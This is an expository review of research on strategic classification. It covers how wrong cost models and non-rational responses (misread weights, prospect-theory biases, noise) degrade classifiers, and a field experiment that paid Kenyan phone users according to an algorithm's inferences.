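| Error in the shift (e, in standard deviations) | Excess risk (percentage points) | Total error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.5% |
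| 0.5 | 1.4 | 3.7% |
| 1 | 5.7 | 8.0% |
| 2 | 22.7 | 25.0% |
| 4 | 46.6 | 48.9% |

A small shift in the boundary adds little loss because qualified and unqualified people are equally common at the best boundary. If the designer moves it slightly too far towards the qualified side, the classifier rejects a few more qualified people but also almost as many more unqualified ones. As in the coin example, the loss is flat around its minimum, and doubling a small shift roughly quadruples the loss. When scores are spread evenly and everyone above 5 is qualified, the classes don't overlap, so the loss grows in proportion to the shift, even when the shift is small.

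If the boundary shifts by 2 standard deviations, it runs through the centre of one class, and the classifier misjudges half of that class. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld conclude that a slightly incorrect cost can do great harm even with such benign data. The formula supports this only where a slightly incorrect cost shifts the boundary far.

### Cheap features

A small error in the behaviour model can ruin a classifier because k depends on the inverse of the cost matrix. Suppose that acceptance is worth 2 and that changing a feature by one unit costs 1. People can then move 2 units. If the designer underestimates the cost by 0.01, the predicted distance is 2.02 units. If the feature instead costs 0.05 per unit, people can move 40 units, but a designer who underestimates the cost by 0.01 predicts 50. The error in the predicted distance is about 500 times as large in the second case, although the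 error in the cost is the same.

The errors add up when there are many features. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld illustrate this with plots in which the centre of each class is at distance 1 from the boundary and σ is 1/√d for d features, so a classifier is almost perfect when d is large and nobody moves. Suppose the budget is 1, the entry in the cost matrix for the kth feature is 1/k², and the designer estimates every entry 1% too low. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's formula then gives an excess risk of less than one percentage point with 300 features and almost 50 points with 400.

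The example is less alarming than it looks. With 300 features at these costs, people can shift their scores by more than 170 times the distance between the boundary and the centre of a class, so a half-percent error in predicting the shift is nearly as large as that distance. Most designers who knew that applicants could move so far would stop using the features that are easiest to change. The designer in the theorem keeps them all at full weight, because someone who is sure of the costs expects to cancel any shift by moving the threshold. In this setting, the assumed cost matrix affects only the threshold, not the weights.

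The same thing happens when there is no bar. Kaur, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Feature Selection*, study Medicare Advantage, a programme in which the US government pays private insurers more for patients with more serious diagnoses, so that insurers have a reason to report extra ones. The designer predicts a continuous outcome with weights θ and subtracts the inflation that the assumed costs imply. If H is the true cost matrix and Ĥ the assumed one, the excess squared error is

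(θᵀ (H⁻¹ − Ĥ⁻¹) θ)².

Here the excess loss grows smoothly with the error in the inverse cost matrix, and halving that error divides the loss by four. But the same small error in the cost itself adds far more loss when the true cost is low. For a single feature with weight 1 and variance 1, assuming a cost of 1.01 when the true cost is 1 adds 0.0001 to the loss. Assuming 0.06 when the true cost is 0.05 adds about 11, whereas leaving the feature out would add only 1. In an example by Kaur and colleagues, the inverse cost is between 0.5 and 2.5. Correcting for the midpoint adds up to 1 to the squared error, while halving the feature's weight and making no correction adds at most 0.64.

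A correct estimate may also become wrong over time. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) models costs that change in response to earlier decisions. In its main example, many US colleges made admission tests optional during the COVID-19 pandemic. This lowered both the demand for test preparation and its price, and families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. A college that had measured the cost of raising a test score before the change would have had the wrong figure a few years later, partly because of its own policy.

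### Why it isn't safe to overestimate movement

One precaution is to assume that people can make larger changes than they probably can. This works in adversarial training, in the sense that a classifier that withstands every change up to a certain size also withstands all smaller ones, since an attacker with fewer options can't do more harm.

With strategic agents, less movement can mean more errors, because a qualified person who moves to the accepted side corrects a mistake the classifier would otherwise make. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld call this a beneficial response. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) likewise notes that strategic behaviour harms the learner only when the person's true label is negative, as when an unqualified person moves to the accepted side. The bar at 7 depends on beneficial responses, so it rejects qualified people if they can't move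 as far as the designer assumed.

In the construction with the parallel planes, a designer who overestimates movement rejects everyone. If only 1% of people are qualified, this gives an error of 1%, compared with 99% for a designer who underestimates movement. A rule that rejects all applicants without looking at them does equally well, so the lower error is not a good argument for caution. With the two bell-shaped classes, the formula is the same for both kinds of mistake. Overestimating the shift by 2 standard deviations raises the error by 23 percentage points, as does underestimating it by the same amount, but overestimating harms the qualified half of the population.

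### The jump to the boundary

So far, people have made perfect best responses, and the designer has been wrong only about their costs. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, argue that best responses are a poor basis for predictions even if the costs are right. ("Microfoundations" is the economists' term for deriving the behaviour of a population from assumptions about individuals.)

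People who make best responses either stay where they are or move exactly to the boundary. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that if anyone moves, the resulting distribution is discontinuous, with a cluster of people exactly on the boundary and an empty gap below it. The usual refinements don't remove the gap. Letting costs differ between people changes who moves but not where they go. People who only approximately maximise their benefit may overshoot the boundary, but they never stop short of it.

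A small change in a classifier's rule can make people's responses jump only if they care solely about passing a threshold. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) separates models of this kind from those in which people value the score itself, as with Medicare payments. When people value the score, a slightly different rule usually leads to a slightly different response.

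Jagadeesan and colleagues looked in published data for the predicted piles and gaps in scores around cut-offs. US credit scores run from 300 to 850, and in 2003 lenders commonly required 620 for their best loans, but the distribution of scores from that year looks continuous. Yelp rounds restaurants' average ratings to the nearest half star, which affects how many customers they get, but the distribution of ratings has no significant jump at the rounding points. High-school exit exams in New York did show jumps at the pass marks until about 2012, because teachers who graded the exams raised some pupils' scores enough to pass. The jumps disappeared after the grading was reformed. So people can produce the predicted pattern if they know the rule and control the score exactly, as the teachers did. The credit data are weaker evidence than the exam data, because lenders also use other information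 and different cut-offs.

### When a few people don't respond

The gap also affects retraining, which can settle only at a stable classifier, one that is the best choice for the data people produce in response to it. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that when a classifier applies a threshold to a single score, a stable threshold exists if everyone makes a best response and also if nobody does. If a random group of people never respond and the rest make best responses, no stable threshold exists, however small either group is.

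In the score example, suppose that everyone can add two points, and that the designer starts with the bar at 5 and retrains repeatedly on the latest data. The people who started between 3 and 5 all raise their scores to 5. None of them are qualified, so the designer moves the bar just above 5. They raise their scores again, along with a few qualified people, and the designer raises the bar again. This stops when the bar reaches 6, because the people who raise their scores to 6 started between 4 and 6, half of them are qualified, and raising the bar further would no longer help.

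Now suppose that a tenth of people never move. As the bar rises, some of them remain between 5 and the bar. They are all qualified, and nobody else is left in that gap, so lowering the bar to 5 would seem to admit only qualified people. When the bar reaches about 5.95, lowering it to 5 looks better on the current data than another small increase. The designer lowers it, the pile of unqualified people follows, and the cycle starts again. In a simulation of 100,000 people by Jagadeesan and colleagues, retraining produces wide swings even if only a very small share of people don't respond.

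This is a problem for designers who retrain without accounting for how people react. When a tenth of people don't move, the bar at 7 misjudges only 2% of the population, while the error is above 10% at every point in the retraining cycle. But the designer who chose 7 has to keep the bar there even though everyone in the data who was rejected with a score between 5 and 7 was qualified.

Another drawback of the best-response model is that it leads to high bars. Jagadeesan and colleagues compare all response models in which nobody spends more than acceptance is worth and lowering the bar never causes an accepted person to be rejected. Under mild conditions, the best-response model gives the highest optimal bar, and therefore the highest *social burden*, the average amount qualified people would have to spend to be accepted. In the score example, the social burden is 0.4 at a bar of 7, a fifth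 of what acceptance is worth, and zero at a bar of 5. If people respond less than perfectly, a designer who assumes best responses will tend to set the bar too high.

### Noisy responses

As an alternative, Jagadeesan and colleagues propose *noisy response*. Each person best-responds to a slightly wrong version of the classifier, whose weights differ from the real ones by normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. Some people then overshoot the real boundary and others stop short, which spreads out the pile and fills the gap.

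The distribution now changes gradually with the classifier. If the designer changes the weights by a distance t, the total-variation distance between the old and new distributions is at most t/(2σ). A classifier is locally stable if no small adjustment would improve its performance on the data it brings about. Such classifiers exist again, even if some people never respond. The optimal bar is lower than under perfect best responses, and in simulations it falls further as the noise grows. *Zeroth-Order Gradient Estimators under Decision-Dependent Noise* (2025) adds noise to the classifier instead, which has a similar smoothing effect. The average error becomes a smooth function of the weights, although each person's response still changes abruptly.

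The smoothing requires a fair amount of noise. With σ = 1, moving the bar by 0.1 changes the distribution by at most 0.05 in total variation. With σ = 0.01, the limit is 5, which is uninformative because total variation can't exceed 1. Noise also makes people harder to classify. If applicants misread the bar at 7 by about a hundredth of a point, as in the earlier example, but in either direction, half of those who climb stop just short of it. The error is then about 10%, and no other bar gives a lower one.

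Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest estimating σ by asking a sample of people how they perceive the classifier. If the estimate is σ̃ and there are d features, they bound the excess risk by

√(d · |σ² − σ̃²| / min(σ², σ̃²)).

This guarantee is weak. With one feature and an estimate of the noise's standard deviation that is 1% too high, it allows an excess of 14 percentage points. The excess can actually be at most about one point, because two normal distributions whose standard deviations differ by 1% are only about 0.005 apart in total variation. Both limits assume that the noise is normal and that the designer knows the costs.

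### How this fits with the proportional bounds

Lin and Zrnic's plug-in bound limits the loss to an amount proportional to the model's error, while Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld show that even the smallest error can be ruinous. These results are compatible because they measure the error differently. The plug-in bound measures how badly the model misjudges the cases each classifier would face, whereas Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's theorem about parallel planes measures the difference between two cost matrices. A small difference in costs can lead to a large difference in populations in two ways.

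A small error in the behaviour model can grow in two steps. A mistake about how hard a feature is to change causes a large error in predicted movement if the feature is easy to change. The effect of that error on decisions then depends on how many people have nearly the same score. Lin and Zrnic's bound limits the total-variation distance to the error in b times the highest density of scores. When scores are evenly spread, an error of 0.1 points gives a limit of 1%. When half of all applicants start at exactly 5.03, the density is infinite and the bound gives no limit. Spreading each half of the applicants over a range of 0.02 points doesn't help, because the density is then 25 per point and the bound is 2.5, while total variation can't exceed 1.

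With the bar at 7, adding 2 points instead of 1.9 puts half of the people in a different place. M is then one half, so the bound allows an excess risk of up to 100% and still holds for this population. For the two bell-shaped classes with centres 2 standard deviations from the boundary, the highest density is about 0.2 per standard deviation. A shift error of 0.2 standard deviations therefore gives a total-variation distance of at most 0.04 and an excess risk of at most 8 percentage points. The actual excess risk is 0.2 percentage points.

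For a linear classifier, a designer can check how much a wrong estimate of b, the number of points people can add, could matter at a particular bar before seeing how anyone responds. Suppose b is between 1.5 and 2.5 and the bar is at 7. Everyone who starts at 5.5 or higher will pass whatever b is, and everyone below 4.5 will fail. Only the people in between are affected by the uncertainty about b, so the classifier's error can vary by at most their share of the old data, which is 10% if scores are evenly spread. The check requires a reliable range for b, which is hard to give when the classifier relies on features that are easy to change, and it assumes that everyone can add the same number of points.

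The theorem about parallel planes rules out a guarantee that holds for every population, but it is little help in estimating how often a designer's guess fails, because ordinary data seldom form two thin sheets separated by a distance that matches the designer's error. The danger is more realistic where many people have similar scores. This can happen when a few yes-or-no features give thousands of applicants the same score, or when people have already gathered just above an earlier cut-off, as in the New York exams. It is also more realistic where a classifier gives a lot of weight to something that is very easy to change.

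## How do people respond to a scoring rule, and what does that cost a classifier built for rational ones?

The results so far assumed a gap between the response model and people's actual behaviour, but its real size depends on how people respond to a scoring rule. The best-response model comes from neoclassical economics. Behavioural economists dispute it, as Jagadeesan and colleagues note, but there is little evidence on how much this matters for classifiers. In *How Strategic Agents Respond*, Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025) call the model's fit to reality an open question, because researchers usually test their methods on fixed datasets or on responses generated from predefined rules.

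### People who misread the weights

Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, keep most of the best-response model but allow people to misjudge how much each feature counts. The classifier computes a weighted sum of a person's features, with weights that sum to 1, and accepts everyone whose total reaches a threshold. People look for the easiest way to reach the threshold, but they calculate it with distorted weights.

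To describe the distortion, Ebrahimi and colleagues use a formula that the economist Drazen Prelec published in 1998 for the way people misjudge probabilities. If the most important feature has weight θ, people perceive its weight as

exp(−(−ln θ)^γ).

When γ is 1, people see the true weights. The lower γ is, the more they underrate a large weight. If two features have weights of 0.78 and 0.22 and γ is 0.5, people perceive the weights as about 0.61 and 0.39, so the features seem more equal than they are. Everyone errs in the same direction, whereas in the noisy-response model people's errors about the weights are random.

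Suppose these are the weights of a résumé and a cover letter, each scored out of 100. An applicant with 40 for her résumé and 60 for her cover letter has a total of 44 but believes it is 48. If her two scores were swapped, her total would be 56 and she would believe it was 52. People who are stronger on the less important feature therefore think they are closer to the bar than they are, and people who are stronger on the more important one think they are further away.

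Ebrahimi and colleagues identify six groups of people who act differently because of such mistakes.

| What the person believes | What she would do with the right weights | What she does with the wrong ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She is above the bar (she is below it) | Moves and gets in | Stays and fails |
| She can reach the bar (she can't) | Stays and fails | Moves and still fails |
| She needs less effort than she really does | Moves and gets in | Stops short and fails |
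| She needs more effort than she really does | Moves and gets in | Overshoots and gets in |
| She is below the bar (she is above it) | Stays and gets in | Moves needlessly and gets in |
| She can't reach the bar (she can) | Moves and gets in | Stays and fails |

The wrong weights change the decision for three of the groups, each time from a pass to a fail. As long as the classifier stays the same, misreading it never helps anyone pass, because anyone who reaches the bar with a wasteful plan could also have reached it with the most efficient one.

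The same groups appear under other cost functions, but the mistakes can be more extreme. If each feature takes a fixed amount of effort per point, the best plan is to put all effort into the feature that raises the score most per unit of effort. A person who slightly misjudges the weights can then put all their effort into the wrong feature.

### Ten hours for a college application

To test whether people misread weights in this way, Ebrahimi and colleagues recruited 100 participants online in September 2024. Each participant advised a family member on a college application by dividing ten hours of work between features. A bar chart showed the true weights that an AI system used to predict admission. There were either two features (a résumé and a cover letter) or four (also an interview and a LinkedIn profile), and the weights were either balanced or unbalanced. The first four hours spent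 on a feature raised its score by 5 points each, the next four by 2.5 each, and any further hours by 1 each.

| Condition | Optimal answers | What counted as optimal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two features, balanced | 21 of 27 | No more than 6 hours on either |
| Four features, balanced | 14 of 25 | No more than 4 hours on any |
| Two features, unbalanced | 5 of 24 | 8 hours on the résumé, 2 on the cover letter |
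| Four features, unbalanced | 1 of 24 | 8 hours on the interview, 2 on the résumé or cover letter |

Participants did worse with more features and much worse with unbalanced weights. In the unbalanced conditions, they spent too little time on the most important feature, falling short by an average of 2.1 hours with two features and 4.1 hours with four. In the hardest condition, 18 of the 24 spent time on the LinkedIn profile, which had so little weight that any time on it was wasted. A few people instead put all ten hours into the most important feature.

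Misreading the weights doesn't explain every mistake. In the balanced conditions, the participants who made mistakes spent too long on the résumé, which started with the lowest score. They may have wanted to improve a weak area, even though a point on the résumé was worth no more than a point elsewhere.

The drop from 21 of 27 to 1 of 24 also exaggerates how much worse people's reasoning became. Someone who ignored the chart and split the time evenly would have been right in both balanced conditions and wrong in both unbalanced ones. Of the 286 ways to divide ten hours among four features in whole hours, 68 are optimal when the weights are balanced, but only 3 are when they are unbalanced.

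The strength of the bias is similarly hard to tell. With weights of 0.78 and 0.22, which Ebrahimi and colleagues use for two features, the fifth hour on the résumé adds 1.95 points, while the first hour on the cover letter adds 1.1. A person spends that fifth hour on the cover letter instead only if she thinks the résumé's weight is below two thirds, which requires a γ of 0.64 or less. She then spends six hours on the résumé rather than eight, and six is close to the average answer. But a mixture of people who answered correctly and people who split the time evenly would produce a similar average.

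The mistakes were common, but in the two-feature condition with these weights, people who made them still achieved about nine tenths of the possible gain. The application starts with a total of 44.4. The best plan raises it to 70.0, compared with 68.3 for a plan with six hours on the résumé and 66.9 for an even split.

How much this would hurt a classifier's accuracy depends on when people stop trying to raise their scores. In the score example with the bar at 7, suppose everyone who wants to get in puts in as much effort as acceptance is worth to them, but wastes 7% of it. People can then add 1.87 points instead of 2, and the bar wrongly rejects only those who start between 5 and 5.13, or 1.3% of the population. If people instead stop as soon as they think they have reached the bar, as in the model of misread weights, anyone who underestimates the distance fails, even if she started just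 below the bar. We can't tell from Ebrahimi and colleagues' study which is more realistic, because participants had no bar to reach and had to spend all ten hours, so nobody could choose not to respond.

The advice was also hypothetical. Participants earned $16 an hour for a task of about five and a half minutes, and no real application depended on their answers. By contrast, phone users in a field experiment in Kenya, discussed below, could earn money by changing their behaviour. People might plan more carefully when their own admission is at stake. But real applicants rarely get a chart with the true weights, so they could easily make larger mistakes than the participants did.

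### When clumsy responses hurt the designer

Ebrahimi and colleagues prove that a classifier's owner can lose as well as benefit when people are bad at gaming it. In the score example, only unqualified people move when the bar is at 5, so if a quarter of them misjudge the rule and fall short, the error drops from 20% to 15%. When the bar is at 7, only qualified people move, and the same rate of misjudgement raises the error from zero to 5%.

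People's mistakes can keep both qualified and unqualified people from being accepted by a fixed classifier. In general, its owner loses from these mistakes if the qualified people kept out would have brought more benefit than the unqualified ones would have done harm. (The printed proposition reverses the conditions for gain and loss, but the proof gives this version.) In simulations with two features and a classifier that ignored strategic behaviour, moving the qualified group was enough to turn a loss into a gain. With unqualified people centred at (20, 30), the owner did worse with biased people than with rational ones when the qualified people were centred at (20, 40), but better when they were centred at (30, 50).

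An owner who knows about the bias can't always repair the damage. In another simulation, the owner chose the best classifier for biased people and still did worse than with rational people. Likewise, in the score example, no bar has an error below 5% if a quarter of the people who move always fall short. The people being classified may still benefit. In the simulation, qualified people were better off overall than if everyone had been rational, because the adjusted classifier accepted some of them without any effort on their part.

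### Advice from language models

People may also depart from the theory because they ask a chatbot what to do. Xie and colleagues compared the theoretical response with advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on hiring, loans, law school, personal income and public assistance. For each setting, they trained a classifier on existing records, drew 1,000 simulated people, and asked the language models how each person should divide effort among two to five features. The prompts described the task but not the classifier.

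The simulated people in the theoretical version know roughly how the classifier reacts to small changes in their features. They weigh the gain in score against a burden that grows with the square of their effort. The same effort changes some features more than others. In the loan setting, for example, it changes the number of open credit lines four times as much as monthly income. Some features, such as income, also affect whether a person is qualified, while others, such as credit lines, affect only the score.

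On average, the language models' advice raised scores and real qualifications about as much as the theoretical response in most settings. GPT-5's advice did better than the theoretical response in two of the five settings. This is possible because the theoretical response saves effort where the gain is small and relies on a linear approximation of the classifier, so it doesn't raise the score as much as possible. GPT-5's average allocations were also closer to the theory than those of the other two models, and the match was better in settings with fewer features.

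The advice to individuals fitted the theory less well. It varied more from person to person than predicted and spread effort more evenly across features. Many participants in the college-application study also spread their effort too evenly, though the tasks were too different for a direct comparison.

Xie and colleagues conclude that the theoretical model is a reasonable proxy for people who follow such advice. This may be true of averages, but a classifier's errors depend on which people cross the bar. In the score example, suppose half of all people can add up to four points and the other half can add none. The average is still two points. But the bar at 7 now accepts half of the unqualified people who start between 3 and 5 and rejects half of the qualified people who start between 5 and 7, which raises the error from zero to 20%.

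The comparison provides little evidence about how people respond on their own. The simulated people follow the advice exactly, and Xie and colleagues chose how much effect each unit of effort has. They leave a comparison with human responses to future work. Their approach is more useful for predicting what people do when they let a language model plan for them. A designer can ask the same model the same question before deployment, although applicants may word it differently or ignore part of the answer.

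### A response model from prospect theory

Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, model a wider range of biases. They use prospect theory, an account by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky of how people choose between uncertain outcomes. In their model, a person with features x makes the change to x′ that maximises

w(p)·(1 − r)^α − κ·w(1 − p)·r^β − κ·λ·c(x, x′)^β.

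Here p is the probability of acceptance after the change, c(x, x′) is the manipulation cost, and λ sets the weight on that cost. The first term is the prospect of a gain, the next is the prospect of a loss, and the last is the effort. With the exponents α and β set to 0.8 and 0.7, the model treats people as less sensitive to each further unit of gain or loss.

The factor κ represents *loss aversion*, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. Lv and colleagues set it to 2.25 and apply it to both effort and rejection.

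The *reference point* r is a person's rough idea of how close she already is to acceptance, on a scale from 0 to 1 and rounded to steps such as 0.2. Someone with a high r expects to be accepted, so acceptance is only a small gain for her and rejection is a large loss.

The function w describes *distorted probabilities*:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

When γ is 0.7, a person treats a 5% chance as about 11% and an 80% chance as about 68%.

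Suppose a change would turn certain rejection into certain acceptance. By this formula, the person makes it if the effort λ·c^β is less than

(1 − r)^α/κ + r^β.

For someone with r = 0, the limit is 0.44. Without loss aversion (κ = 1) it would be 1, so she gives up on many changes that would otherwise be worthwhile. For someone with r = 0.8, who thinks she is nearly there, the limit is 0.98. People far below the bar therefore give up more easily than people just below it. In the score example with the bar at 7, the people within reach who give up first are those who start just above 5, and they are qualified.

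A designer can estimate the parameters from data on how people changed their features. The designer lists some feasible changes for each person, including no change, and then finds the parameters that make the observed choices most likely. Researchers who study security games have fitted similar models to human choices.

### Staying put and overshooting

Lv and colleagues prove one proposition about over-defence and another about under-defence, both for a classifier trained on best responses. For over-defence, let A be the group of people whom the best-response model expects to move but who stay where they are. Let τ be the share of A for whom the decision would have been different if they had moved. Let ε be the share of A whom the classifier would have misjudged even then. If everyone else responds as predicted, the total error rises by at least

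P(A)·(τ − 2ε),

where P(A) is the group's share of the population.

In the score example with the bar at 7, suppose that half of the people who start between 5 and 7 stay put. Then P(A) is 10%, τ is 1 and ε is 0, so the lower bound on the rise in error is 10 percentage points, and the error rises by exactly that much. With the bar at 5, suppose that half of those who start between 3 and 5 stay put. P(A) and τ are the same, but ε is now 1, because the classifier would have wrongly accepted everyone in the group if they had moved. The bound is negative, so it doesn't guarantee any rise in error, and the error falls by 10 points.

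The proof doesn't rely on prospect theory, since it holds whatever people's reason for abstaining, whether loss aversion or not having heard of the rule. The proposition therefore shows when abstention does harm, but how many people abstain has to be measured.

The proposition on under-defence has the same form, but the group now consists of people who were expected to move and who move further than predicted. Lv and colleagues illustrate it with a linear classifier, but the illustration fails because the best-response model already has these people crossing the threshold and being accepted. If they go further in the same direction, they are still accepted, so the decision doesn't change and τ is zero. A linear classifier wrongly accepts more people than predicted only when people who were predicted to be rejected get in, such as unqualified applicants who overrate their chances and spend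 more than acceptance is worth. Overshooting can matter when the boundary is curved. For example, if a classifier accepts only scores between 5 and 6, someone who moves too far ends up above 6 and is rejected.

### The simulated cost

To measure the loss in accuracy, Lv and colleagues trained linear classifiers on five real datasets and one of simulated mobile payments. They trained one version for best responses and another for the responses that prospect theory predicts, then tested both on simulated people who were either rational or biased. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

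| Dataset | Trained for rational people, tested on rational | Trained for rational people, tested on biased | Trained for biased people, tested on rational | Trained for biased people, tested on biased |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult income | 78.5 | 72.4 | 75.3 | 81.5 |
| Credit-card default | 76.1 | 69.5 | 77.0 | 82.4 |
| Diabetes | 70.3 | 64.7 | 71.2 | 74.5 |
| German credit | 74.3 | 68.2 | 75.2 | 79.4 |
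| Spam | 83.9 | 78.4 | 82.9 | 89.3 |
| Mobile payments | 81.6 | 73.2 | 80.4 | 85.2 |

Classifiers trained for rational people lost between 5.5 and 8.4 percentage points when people were biased. This loss is substantial but far smaller than the worst-case theorems allow. Classifiers trained for biased people did 9 to 13 points better on biased people.

However, the biased people in the test followed the same theory that the new method used in training. Lv and colleagues divided them into three or four groups with slightly different parameters. In one run, κ was 1.80, 2.00 or 2.25 and γ was between 0.65 and 0.75, while the new classifier was trained with values of 2.25 and 0.7, so people responded almost exactly as its training assumed. The loss of 5.5 to 8.4 points is therefore how much a best-response classifier would lose if prospect theory with roughly these parameters were correct.

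A designer who expects biased people can also be wrong. When people were rational, the classifier trained for biased people was 3.2 points less accurate on the Adult income data than the one trained for rational people. It was about one point less accurate on spam and mobile payments, and about one point more accurate on the remaining three datasets. A classifier trained on exactly the right response should be less accurate only by chance or because of imperfect training, and these one-point differences are smaller than the standard deviations of the results.

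Lv and colleagues also tested a mixed population in which 20% of people were rational, and the new method was ahead by 4 to 9 points. They then varied the share of rational people, but the results are slightly inconsistent. The accuracy of a fixed classifier on a mixed population is the weighted average of its accuracy on each part. Raising the share of rational people from 10% to 40% should therefore have made the best-response classifier about 1.8 points more accurate on the Adult income data. The reported gain is 0.6 points, which is another reason not to read much into small differences.

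The method wasn't sensitive to the exact parameters. Accuracy changed by no more than about 0.3 points when Lv and colleagues varied κ between 1.75 and 2.75 and γ between 0.6 and 0.8. Leaving one of the three biases out of the response model lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 1.5 points. These tests only cover mistakes within prospect theory, so they don't show how the method handles people who follow some other rule, such as dividing their effort evenly or working on their weakest feature, as participants in the college-application study may have done.

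Lv and colleagues' theoretical guarantee has the same limit because it is also the total-variation bound. Assuming prospect theory gives a better guarantee than assuming best responses only if prospect theory is closer to how people actually behave.

Lv and colleagues report one comparison with human data. On a set of hiring decisions, the classifier based on prospect theory was 79.8% accurate, compared with 68.4% for the one based on best responses. On a set of medical decisions, the figures were 78.3% and 71.9%. The theory's predictions of how people would change their features were also closer to the recorded changes. Lv and colleagues credit both datasets to the 2025 conference version of the study by Ebrahimi and colleagues. The 2024 version reports only the college-application task, which records how people divided their hours but not whether any applicant was qualified, so it can't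 be used to measure a classifier's accuracy. Without knowing where the labels in the hiring and medical datasets come from, it is hard to treat these figures as evidence that the method would work on real applicants.

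## Did strategy-aware training work on real phone users in Kenya?

Most of the experiments so far simulated the people doing the gaming. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) report a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. An app paid them according to what an algorithm inferred about them from their phone use, so they could earn real money by changing their behaviour. When participants could see the algorithm's formula, rules trained on anticipated behaviour had errors about 11% smaller than standard rules did.

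Björkegren and colleagues designed the app to resemble digital credit, in which lenders compute credit scores from how people use their phones. More than a quarter of Kenyan adults had such a loan in 2018. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so they paid people for using their phones the way a high earner would, for example. They registered the design and analysis plan in advance.

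### The estimator

The rule in this experiment has no bar. A person with features x receives α + β·x, so each extra unit of a feature with a positive weight brings a little more money. Each person has a natural behaviour x⁰, and moving away from it costs

½ (x − x⁰)ᵀ C (x − x⁰),

where C is that person's cost matrix. With this quadratic cost, each further call or text takes more effort than the last. The best response is x⁰ + C⁻¹β. If only one feature counts, this means that people change it by its weight divided by its cost.

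If y is the payment that a person ought to get, ordinary least squares chooses the α and β that minimise the average of (y − α − β·x⁰)². The *strategy-robust* rule instead minimises the average of

(y − α − β·(x⁰ + C⁻¹β))².

This is strategic ERM with a squared error in place of a count of misjudged people.

If gaming the rule were equally hard for everyone, everyone's payment would rise by the same amount, and the designer could subtract that amount from α without losing any accuracy, much like raising the bar to 7 in the score example. Accuracy suffers when some people can game the rule more easily than others, because a high score may then mean either that someone has a high income or that she is good at gaming the rule.

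Suppose the right payment is a person's calls plus her texts, each measured in standard deviations from the average, and the two are unrelated. For each unit of weight the payment rule gives a feature, people add an average of 1 unit if the feature is texts and 0.1 units if it is calls. Half of people never respond to incentives, and the other half respond twice as strongly as the average. The standard rule gives both features a weight of 1, so those who respond add 2 units of texts and 0.2 units of calls, and the rule overpays them by 2.2. The table compares this rule with others.

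| Rule | Weight on texts | Weight on calls | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.42 |
| Robust, with the right costs | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.36 |
| Robust, with costs assumed ten times too high | 0.98 | 1.00 | 2.03 |
| Robust, with costs assumed ten times too low | 0.11 | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| Same payment for everyone | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |

When the designer correctly estimates how hard each behaviour is to game, the robust rule almost halves the weight on texts but hardly changes the weight on calls. A designer who overestimates the difficulty ends up close to the standard rule, while one who underestimates it throws away useful information.

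Strategy-aware training doesn't always reduce the weight on a feature that is easy to change. If the people who should receive more also find it easier to game the rule, the change in their behaviour helps identify them. In one such simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, ordinary least squares became slightly more accurate when people responded to the rule, and the robust rule halved the remaining squared error.

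### Measuring the cost of single behaviours

The experiment ran for 27 weeks, ending in January 2020, and went through these steps.

1. In control weeks, participants received the same payment however they used their phones. The app recorded more than 1,000 features of their natural behaviour, such as how many texts they sent each evening.
2. In other weeks, the app offered each participant a random amount for a single behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. Some participants lost money for each call or text instead.
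3. The researchers estimated the cost matrix from how much people's behaviour changed with the payment.
4. They computed a standard rule and a robust rule for each of several traits.
5. In the last eight weeks, they randomly assigned participants a trait, a rule, and whether they could see the formula.

The table shows some of the estimated costs. The last column gives the change they imply for a typical participant who earns one cent per unit.

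| Behaviour | Cost (cents per unit squared) | Extra units per week at one cent each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Texts in the evening, sent or received | 0.057 | 18 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Calls with someone not in the phone's contacts | 1.93 | 0.5 |
| Different people who text the participant | 6.04 | 0.2 |

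Texts were much easier to change than calls. Making calls was easier than getting other people to call, but sending texts was about as easy as getting other people to send them. Averages and measures of day-to-day variation were harder to change than simple counts. Participants who described their technical skills as advanced found gaming the algorithm about 9% easier than the rest. Taking all differences between participants into account, those at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as those at the 10th.

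Many of the individual estimates are imprecise. In a direct comparison, paying one extra cent per text raised the number of texts sent by 24.5 a week, with a standard error of 16.1. The evidence that people responded to payments at all is much stronger, because it combines many behaviours.

The quadratic cost implies that doubling a payment doubles the response. This was roughly true, although people reacted less to penalties than to rewards. Björkegren and colleagues also assumed that paying for one behaviour doesn't affect the others. But people paid for missed incoming calls also sent more texts, perhaps to ask friends to call them. The researchers could not measure most of these side effects precisely enough to use them.

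### Two rules for income

Björkegren and colleagues derived the standard rules with LASSO, a form of least squares that penalises large weights and sets many of them to zero. They limited all rules to three features so that participants could read them on a small screen.

The standard rule for income started at about $3.01. It added 0.625 cents for each call made and 0.065 cents for each text received, and deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent. The robust rule started at $3.05 and kept most of the amount added for each call, at 0.542 cents. It did not use the total number of texts received. It deducted only 0.107 cents for each text sent, and another 0.121 cents for each text sent or received in the evening.

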